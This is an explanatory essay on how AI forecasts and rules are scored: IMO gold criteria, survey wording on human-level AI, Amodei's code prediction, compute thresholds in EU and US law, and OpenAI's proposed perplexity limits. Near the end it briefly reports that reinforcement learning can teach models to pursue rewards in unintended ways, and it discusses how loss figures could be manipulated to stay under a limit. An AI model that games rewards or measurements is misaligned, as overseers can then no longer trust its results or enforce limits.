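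A score of 28 fails under every set of rules because the gold cutoff was 29. If slightly weaker results from the human contestants had lowered the cutoff to 28, the system would have earned gold on points alone, but the Grand Challenge and Christiano's terms would still have ruled it out because it took too long. Under ordinary marking, a single point for partial work on either unsolved problem would also have been enough for gold. The Grand Challenge and Christiano give no partial credit, so every score is a multiple of seven and a cutoff of 29 in practice requires 35.

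In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced IMO scores of 35, with five problems solved. Both systems worked in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour sessions. OpenAI had three former medalists grade each proof and required them to agree. Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the IMO's own coordinators (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Neither model was public at the time of the contest.

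| Rule | DeepMind 2024 | OpenAI 2025 | DeepMind 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score, no other condition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's terms | No | Yes, if its grading is defensible | Yes |
| Metaculus (open-source) | No | No | No |
| Grand Challenge | No | No | No |

This reversal did happen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores Yudkowsky's side of the bet as a hit, while the Metaculus question was still open in October 2025 with an estimated date of August 2026. An open model released that autumn could have met Metaculus's condition by solving the 2025 problems, but it would have come too late for the Grand Challenge, which required release before the contest.

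The 2025 gold cutoff was 35 points, exactly what both companies scored. A stricter grader who took one point off one proof would have changed the result from gold to silver. This matters more for OpenAI, which chose its own graders. Christiano had written in advance that he did not want to argue over whether a proof earned six points or seven, so losing that point would probably not have changed the outcome of the bet.

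The 4.5-hour limit is also looser than it sounds, because neither the Grand Challenge nor Christiano capped the computing power a system could use in that time. Google DeepMind's model explored many solutions in parallel before giving a final answer. The IMO checked the proofs, but its president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the IMO could not validate how the companies produced them, including how much computing they used and whether humans were involved.

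Traders bet money on markets with these clauses. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* named the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize, to verify the outcome. Polymarket's market named the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as its sources. Its last trades priced "Yes" at a tenth of a cent, months after two AI systems had reached a gold-medal score. Someone who read that price as doubt about AI's mathematical ability would have been misled.

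The bet itself can be scored in bits. A forecaster gains on a rival by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky gained

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit},$$

and if it didn't, Christiano gained $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, or about 0.13 bits. Christiano's terms give the bit to Yudkowsky. The Grand Challenge's rules would have given the 0.13 bits to Christiano, for the same two proofs-of-concept from the same two companies.

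### The hardest problem, by rule and by result

Christiano had also put a 4% chance on an AI solving the contest's hardest problem. His prediction included a procedure for identifying that problem, to avoid an argument afterwards. It would normally be problem 6, but it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

In 2024 problem 6 was algebra, and only five of the 609 contestants solved it. Google DeepMind's system also solved it, but failed on problem 3, which the procedure selected as the hardest because it was combinatorics. The system had therefore solved the hardest problem of the year judged by the contestants' results, but not under the rule. The time limit would probably have disqualified its proof of problem 6 anyway. Christiano had said that choosing the hardest problem after seeing the test would be better in principle,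 but that committing to a procedure seemed safer.

In 2025 the procedure selected problem 6, which neither company's system solved. So an AI can win gold without solving the hardest problem, or do the reverse. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that that year's medals showed only incremental progress, because five of the problems were easy to medium by IMO standards and the sixth was exceptionally hard. On that view, "yes" was the correct resolution but gave little evidence of new AI capabilities.

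### Every task or every occupation

Questions about human-level AI have no cutoff score, but small differences in wording can move the answers by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

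| Combined forecast | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any respondent contradicted themselves. But the claim that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2050" is true if the tasks wording is used and false if the occupations wording is used.

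Both questions included instructions to consider feasibility rather than adoption by employers, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have pictured more physical work when they read "occupation", or considered adoption despite the instruction.

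One could find the last two explanations the most plausible account of how people read questions, but the survey can't separate them.

The single dates also depend on how the answers were combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. A minority who think full automation is centuries away can make that year much later. This may be why the dates for the two wordings are only ten years apart when the average reaches 10%.

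The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used another definition. Its panel forecast when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

Although this question is about occupations, the dates are close to the survey's answer for tasks. Leaving out physical jobs should bring the date forward, and the panel also had more than two further years of AI progress to go on. The assumption at the end could matter just as much. If $F(y)$ is the chance of reaching the milestone by year $y$, the median year given that it happens by 2100 is the one that satisfies

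$$F(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}F(2100).$$

A straight line between the survey's 10% and 50% points for occupations gives a 42% chance by 2100. Adding "assuming it happens this century" could move the 50% date from 2116 to around 2059, when the line reaches half of that chance (21%), without anybody changing their mind. This estimate is rough because the real curve isn't straight.

### Four tests for a weakly general AI

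Metaculus took the opposite approach in its question on "weakly general" AI, replacing the broad idea with four tests that one unified system has to pass:

- a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver award
- at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret
- a 75th-percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
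- exploring all 24 rooms of the first level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

"Unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or report its progress in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude four specialist programs packaged as one.

AI Forecast Ledger still listed the question as pending in August 2026, more than a year after AI reached gold-medal scores on mathematics far harder than the SAT's. The dispute over whether some system already qualifies is largely about conditions that have little to do with general intelligence. Developers train large models on much of the public web, which contains many old SAT exams, so a model could get a perfect score and still fail to qualify because of its training data, and outsiders usually couldn't check what that data contained.

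The Turing test is also open to interpretation. The Loebner contest was last held in 2019, so nobody can settle the question by entering a model. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a persona, but less than half the time without one. Whether that counts as "reliably" passing depends on the prompt, the length of the conversation and how expert the judges have to be.

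With four tests, the resolution date also depends on whichever test is passed last. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test and the results were independent, it would pass all four only 66% of the time. A laboratory has little commercial reason to spend 100 hours of play on a 1984 video game, so the question could stay open because nobody had tried. Someone who wants to know when AI became broadly capable would then get a date that is too late.

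### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a prediction that had no written criteria. He expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

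Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported the prediction as 90% of "all the code produced". A photo caption omitted the "may" from Amodei's claim that AI may be writing all code in a year. In the original wording, "the code" could mean Anthropic's code, code at leading companies or all software, and "writing" could include a script that someone runs once and deletes.

Suppose that in one week at a software firm, AI writes 9,000 lines of code and people write 1,000. Only 1,000 of the AI's lines end up in the product, along with all of the people's. The AI's lines arrive in 5 large changes and the people's in 20 small ones.

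| Measure | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Lines kept | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Changes accepted | 5 | 20 | 20% |

The first two shares resemble the real estimates for Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* looked at the company a little over seven months after the prediction, past its six-month deadline. It put AI's share of merged lines (those that enter a shared codebase) at about 50%. The share was probably closer to 90% if all code that was at all useful is counted, including one-off scripts. Both figures are informed estimates based partly on private conversations with staff.

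| Whose code | All useful code | Merged lines |
|---|---|---|
| Some Anthropic teams | Hit | Hit, at around 90% |
| Anthropic as a whole | Close to a hit | Miss, at around 50% |
| Leading labs on average | Unclear | Very probably a miss |
| All professional software | Very probably a miss | Miss |

The verdict for the leading labs follows mostly from arithmetic. If four labs merged equal amounts of code and Anthropic's share was 50%, the other three would have needed to average 103% to bring the group to 90%. With five labs, the other four would all have needed 100%. Across all software, people working without AI would have had to write less than a tenth of the world's new code by September 2025. The estimates don't cover accepted changes, but AI's share of those could be well above or below its share of lines, depending on whether AI or people make the large changes.

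Redwood Research and AI Forecast Ledger scored the prediction a miss. The people who scored it a hit were mostly at Anthropic. In September 2025, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, but the lower end of that range would be a miss. In a later interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, Amodei called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". News articles then repeated the stronger version.

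Amodei gave a fuller account to Patel in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but called it "a very weak criterion". He then listed harder criteria in order: AI writing all lines of code, AI doing 90% of today's software engineering tasks, AI doing all of those tasks, and a 90% fall in demand for engineers. He said people had taken a prediction about 90% of the lines of code to mean that 90% of software engineers would no longer be needed. Fortune's article gives this some support, since it opened with the thousands of jobs that the prediction could eliminate.

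In the same interview, Amodei said he had made the prediction "eight or nine months ago", when it was about eleven. Counting from the later date would have moved the six-month deadline from September to around the end of 2025. The extra time could matter because Redwood Research had expected a reasonable version of the milestone to take 9 to 15 months. A claim that AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code could be false in October 2025 and true by the following spring, which would make Amodei right about the direction but too early on the date.

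Even if the prediction had clearly come true, it would have been weak evidence about productivity. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, already write all the code that computers run. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the lines would get less than twice as much done, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

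### What strict rules miss and loose rules leave open

Whether a strict rule misses the point depends on what people wanted the question to test. When Google DeepMind announced its 2025 result, members of the Lean community discussed whether it met the Grand Challenge. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, counted two of four criteria as unmet, because the proofs weren't in Lean and nobody outside could reproduce them. Another member suggested relaxing both requirements, since the IMO had verified the proofs. Thaman objected that nobody could waive agreed criteria afterwards. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, added that the challenge had "absolutely" been meant to demand proof software and open-source methods. A secret model that wrote excellent proofs in English therefore didn't count for Buzzard, but it did for Yudkowsky, who cared whether the capability existed.

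Looser rules leave such decisions to whoever settles the question, so traders have to predict that person's ruling as well as the AI's performance. Early in 2025, two traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* disagreed about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. One thought it should count if the model had never seen them, while the other thought the model had to exist before the contest. The market's text supported the second reading, but it also allowed an acknowledgment from either Christiano or Yudkowsky to settle the question. Traders had already bet thousands in play money on their own interpretations when Christiano ended the argument by saying that only the 2025 contest would count.

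*Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) needed a harder judgment. The market's creator resolved it as no on 29 July, relying on an independent test in which no public model came close. A trader pointed to new research in which careful prompting got gold-level answers from an existing public model. The creator rejected this evidence because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled many solutions, and because people could unintentionally steer a model toward answers that were already online.

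That decision was defensible, but the written criteria didn't mention hints. Google DeepMind had also put general hints on IMO problems in its model's instructions and given it access to a collection of good solutions to other problems. It did so before the contest's answers were public, which is an important difference, but a resolver who banned all hints would have rejected that gold too. The market's creator offered to refund "Yes" bettors twice what they would have won if the same prompts and models also reached gold or near-gold in 2026.

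When a prediction is vague, a grader can even choose what to measure. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger scores this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Headcount is a good test of the advice about training, but the forecast was about whether software would read scans better than radiologists, and a profession can grow while software overtakes it at one of its tasks.

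By August 2026 the Ledger had settled five predictions and scored one of them, the Olympiad gold, as a hit. Under the Grand Challenge's rules the gold would not count, and the score would be zero out of five. If the Ledger kept the gold and also accepted Amodei's qualifier "at least at some places" for the code prediction, the score would be two out of five.

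## Legal thresholds and a proposed limit on capability

Whether a law covers a particular AI model matters more than whether someone graded Amodei's prediction too harshly, because the developer of a covered model has to assess its dangers and report serious incidents to a regulator. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have tied such duties to *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to make a model.

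### Why laws count arithmetic

Training a language model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers. A developer knows roughly how many of these operations, or how much compute, training will take before it starts, because it has to reserve enough chips. A regulator can therefore learn about a powerful model before it exists. Tests of dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model, and their results depend on the test harness. Compute also correlates with capability, at least among models of the same type and period, and large amounts cost so much that a high threshold excludes universities and small companies.

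Training compute becomes a weaker guide to capability as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model trained next year with about half the threshold compute will match one just over the threshold this year. Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses while answering. A model that reasons for an hour may do much better than one that replies at once, even if both took the same compute to train.

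### What each law counts

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning harm on the scale of the whole Union, if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. According to the Act's explanatory text, this total includes the compute for everything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, including pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The developer calculates the total itself and has two weeks to notify the European Commission after it reaches the threshold or learns that it will.

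The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a lower, indicative threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if it took more than $10^{23}$ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much compute it took to train.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That threshold is $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk and $10^{23}$ for any other.

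That fallback can reverse the verdict. Suppose the original model took $9\times10^{24}$ operations to train, just under the systemic-risk line, and a company uses $10^{23}$ to adapt it. If the company knows the original figure, its limit is $3\times10^{24}$, and it stays far below that. If it doesn't know the figure, its limit is about $3.3\times10^{22}$, some 90 times lower, and the same work makes it a provider.

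California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model it intends to exceed that threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

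New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required a compute cost above $100 million as well as $10^{26}$ operations. It also covered *distilled* models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, if their compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law.

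| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | More than $10^{25}$ | More than $10^{26}$ | More than $10^{26}$ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who counts | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Tolerance | 30%, under the guidelines | None stated | None stated |
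| Revenue test | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

None of the three laws mentions abandoned training runs. A run probably doesn't count if it adds nothing to the finished model. A run is harder to exclude if it produced training data or an early version that the developer later built on.

The state definitions could spread to federal law. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify recent state laws, including these two, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

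### One model on both sides of the line

For an ordinary language model with $N$ parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on $D$ tokens of text, the usual estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, make a prediction, and the other four work out how to improve the prediction. A model with $2.5\times10^{11}$ parameters trained on $6\times10^{12}$ tokens therefore uses about $9\times10^{24}$ operations in pretraining, 10% below the EU threshold.

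Suppose the developer also has a model of the same size write a trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes only two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds $5\times10^{23}$ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add another $7\times10^{23}$.

| What counts | Total | EU presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $9.0\times10^{24}$ | No |
| Pretraining and later training | $9.7\times10^{24}$ | No |
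| Pretraining, later training and synthetic data | $1.02\times10^{25}$ | Yes |

The EU uses the last rule, so the presumption applies. The same clause could matter in California if every figure were ten times larger, because the total would be $9.7\times10^{25}$ without synthetic data and $1.02\times10^{26}$ with it. SB 53 doesn't list synthetic data, so a developer could argue that generating text is not part of a "training run". A regulator could answer that a developer who generates text solely to train a model is already training it.

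The total is also only an estimate. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30%. For a reported $1.02\times10^{25}$, the true value could be from about $0.71\times10^{25}$ to $1.33\times10^{25}$. The reported total is only 2% over the threshold, so two honest engineers could easily put the model on opposite sides of it.

They might do so by using different methods. Besides the formula, the guidelines allow a calculation from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Estimating that share at 40% instead of 35% raises the total by 14%.

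The formula should also count only the parameters a model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations with the smaller number and $6\times10^{25}$ with the larger, which are on opposite sides of the EU line. Using the larger number is an error rather than a choice of specification, because the unused parameters take no part in the arithmetic.

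### Real models near the lines

In November 2023, the US company Inflection AI said it had trained its model Inflection-2 with about $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The Act's presumption requires *more* than $10^{25}$, so this approximate figure doesn't settle whether the presumption would apply to the model.

Meta reported $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of the American ones, so EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but California law does not class it as a frontier model. Neither verdict depends on the details of the counting, since no ordinary dispute about synthetic data would change the total by a factor of two.

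The more important case arose in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and often far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that McCandlish explicitly included models that had advanced the frontier of capability. If his figures include all the operations that SB 53 counts, some of the most capable models in the world are not "frontier models" under California law.

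The report describes the figure as the compute for a single training run, so it may leave out later reinforcement learning or the compute used for an earlier model that Anthropic then modified. Any such omission could change the verdict for a model at $9\times10^{25}$, though not for one far below $10^{26}$. The word "most" also allows for some Claude models above the threshold, and one such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. The company could therefore be covered by the law while many of its best models are not. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them.

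### Who has to make the case

The Commission can depart from the EU's threshold in either direction. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria include the size and quality of the training data, test results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there.

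In the example above, the difference between $9.7\times10^{24}$ and $1.02\times10^{25}$ therefore determines who has to make the case. The developer has to argue that a model above the threshold should be excluded, whereas the Commission has to argue that a model below it should be included. That is a sensible use of a number with a 30% tolerance, though it takes time and leaves developers near the threshold less certain of their position.

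SB 53 has no such procedure. The law covers a model trained with $1.01\times10^{26}$ operations but not one trained with $9.9\times10^{25}$, whatever either can do. California has a slower remedy, in which the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature.

### Forty-five million users

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, relies on counting users, which has its own complications. The Commission can designate a search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A designated service must assess and reduce the risks it creates for society and pay for independent audits.

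An active user of a search engine is someone who submits a query and sees results. The law leaves the counting to the company, which must publish the average number of active users over the past six months at least twice a year. The company should leave out bots and, if it can without extra tracking, avoid counting a person twice for using both a phone and a laptop.

OpenAI publishes figures for ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web.

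| Six months ending | Average monthly users in the EU | Compared with 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | 75% below |
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 8% below |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 168% above |

The averaging rule may have changed the verdict in March 2025. If monthly users had risen steadily from 26.3 million to 56.3 million over those six months, the average would be 41.3 million, but the last two months would be above 45 million. OpenAI didn't publish monthly figures, so this is only a possibility. Averaging protects a service from designation after one unusual month, but it also delays designation of a service growing this fast.

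Which part of a service to count can matter even more. Zalando, an online fashion shop, argued that only customers who saw products from outside sellers should count, which gave about 30 million users instead of 83 million. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025 because Zalando couldn't show which customers had seen those products. The same problem arises with ChatGPT, because people also use it for tasks other than search, such as rewriting a letter. OpenAI's figures cover only the search feature. ChatGPT as a whole must have had more users, and might well have had more than 45 million in March 2025.

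By September, the search feature had passed the threshold by so much that no reasonable way of removing duplicates would bring it back under. But passing the threshold creates no duties without a decision from the Commission. The Commission responded by assessing whether and how to designate ChatGPT, but by the end of 2025 it had designated neither the chatbot nor its search feature. Leaving the list is harder than joining it, because a service has to stay below 45 million users for a full year.

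### A limit measured in perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting something closer to capability itself than compute, which measures what goes into a model, or user numbers, which measure its reach. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should adopt *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. Pachocki sees prediction as the source of the intelligence that other training methods then harness.

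On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would need evidence of adequate safeguards to go past each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

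To calculate perplexity, an evaluator gives a model a text and looks up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the last step is to see how likely the model thought "chocolate" was after the first three words. The average loss over $T$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t,$$

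where $p_t$ is the probability given to the $t$-th token. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, and $L$ itself is called the log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Lower is better for both.

The log-perplexities below are easier to read as typical probabilities, since $e^{-L}$ is the geometric mean of the $p_t$. They are OpenAI's figures, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

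| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Upper end of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 | 2.01 | 50% |

The loss of a model that does original mathematics is only 0.23 away from that of GPT-3.5, so small differences in how a company measures loss could decide whether it has crossed a limit.

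### Tokens, bytes and the choice of text

The most basic of those differences is how companies divide text into tokens. A model that predicts shorter tokens has an easier task at each step. Dividing the loss by the average number of bytes in a token corrects for this.

| | Loss per token | Bytes per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Model Y | 0.9 | 3 | 0.30 |

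Y predicts better per token, but X predicts better per byte. Only the per-byte comparison is fair, because a text has the same number of bytes for every model.

This matters in practice for the two leading companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected on the day of Pachocki's post that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. With the token lengths in the table, a limit of 0.70 per token would stop X's developer at 0.175 per byte and Y's at 0.233, when Y was still much worse at predicting. Y would need a limit of 0.525 per token to be held to the same standard as X.

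Several people at OpenAI replied that this was not yet a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens wasn't hard. Both points are fair. Pachocki asked for "some key metric we can track across labs" and based the suggested limits on "perplexity and other measurements", which allows for a correction. But the published range of 0.68 to 0.70 is in OpenAI's own units, so another company can't use it without a conversion.

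OpenAI's own series may have a similar problem. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the published numbers may not correct for this. GPT-4o's loss is about 0.904, almost the same as GPT-4's 0.91. If the newer tokens were 5% longer, 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on the old scale, a clear improvement over GPT-4.

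There is no simple way to correct for the choice of text. OpenAI uses a fixed set of its own private code, which it keeps out of training so that its models can't have memorized it. Because the set is fixed, OpenAI's models can be compared with one another. But Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared but their heights can't, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. OpenAI also acknowledges that its set is small.

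Code is a defensible choice for a company worried about AI that improves AI, but a developer could lower its model's loss on code by training on more code and less of everything else. The model would then approach the limit without being any better at, say, biology. A company that trained on less code and more of everything else could stay under the limit for longer. A common limit would require measuring every model on the same text, which no company had trained on and which someone other than the companies kept secret.

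### METR's reading of the curve

How soon a limit would bind depends on how fast the loss is falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR two days after their publication. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of models since GPT-3.5, leaving out one unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

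Starting from 0.76, a model would reach 0.70 in under five months at the recent rate but in 2.7 years at the earlier one. At the average rate of the whole fall from GPT-3.5's 0.99, which took about four years, it would take roughly one year.

Converting from tokens to bytes wouldn't affect the ratio of 7.1 if OpenAI had used the same tokens throughout, because both slopes would shrink by the same factor. Applying the 5% correction above for the suspected change of tokens would make the earlier decline steeper and reduce the ratio to roughly four, which would still be a striking acceleration. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, which it doubts but doesn't rule out.

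In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) accepted the numbers but not METR's explanation of them. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, in a model released around March 2026. If so, part of the steep trend is catch-up, and the rate should slow once the backlog is used up. gw didn't claim to be certain, but thought METR should have treated this as the default hypothesis. It fits the data well, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite being almost three years apart. The backlog explanation matters for forecasts, but it wouldn't make the models already released any less capable.

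Whether AI progress sped up in 2026 also depends on the measure. ECI and MCI, two indices that summarize what finished models can do, show no break like the one in the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation, published by METR on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that predicts single tokens much better may not yet gain as much from reasoning at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports. So far, the claim that progress accelerated is well supported for OpenAI's pretraining but not for capability in general.

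### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The main limitation of pretraining loss is that it doesn't measure what a model learns later, in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability, where higher is better.

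| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, while a limit at an index of 145 would have done the opposite. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) uses the same pair to show that the less capable model would have hit a loss limit first. Loss and index also diverge among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

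These examples are from 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning produced most of OpenAI's gains, so they are weaker evidence about late 2026, when pretraining was improving quickly again. They still show that capability can rise a lot without crossing a loss limit, and this could happen again.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse, while barely harming the model, by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. For example, a model with a loss of 0.175 per byte scores 0.70 per token if its tokens average four bytes and 0.875 if they average five. Measuring loss per byte would close that loophole, but not the others. Zach Stein-Perlman made much the same objection in the comments on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures, except by a company that deliberately sabotages its results on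 a particular dataset. A law could punish such sabotage, but the OpenAI proposal has no penalties so far.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining alone to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier because it can teach a model to pursue rewards in ways nobody intended. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

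Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity as well as other measurements, so these objections apply most strongly to a simpler rule than the one OpenAI described. Perplexity also has an advantage over the compute thresholds now in law. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought it much better than compute because a large part of recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. McCandlish's statement about Claude supports this. An efficiently trained model can fall outside California's definition by using far less than $10^{26}$ operations, but if it predicts text better, its loss will be lower regardless of how much compute it used.

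Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute to a capability limit, partly because companies that stop at a capability limit would keep discovering better methods, and anyone who obtained those methods could quickly exceed the limit.

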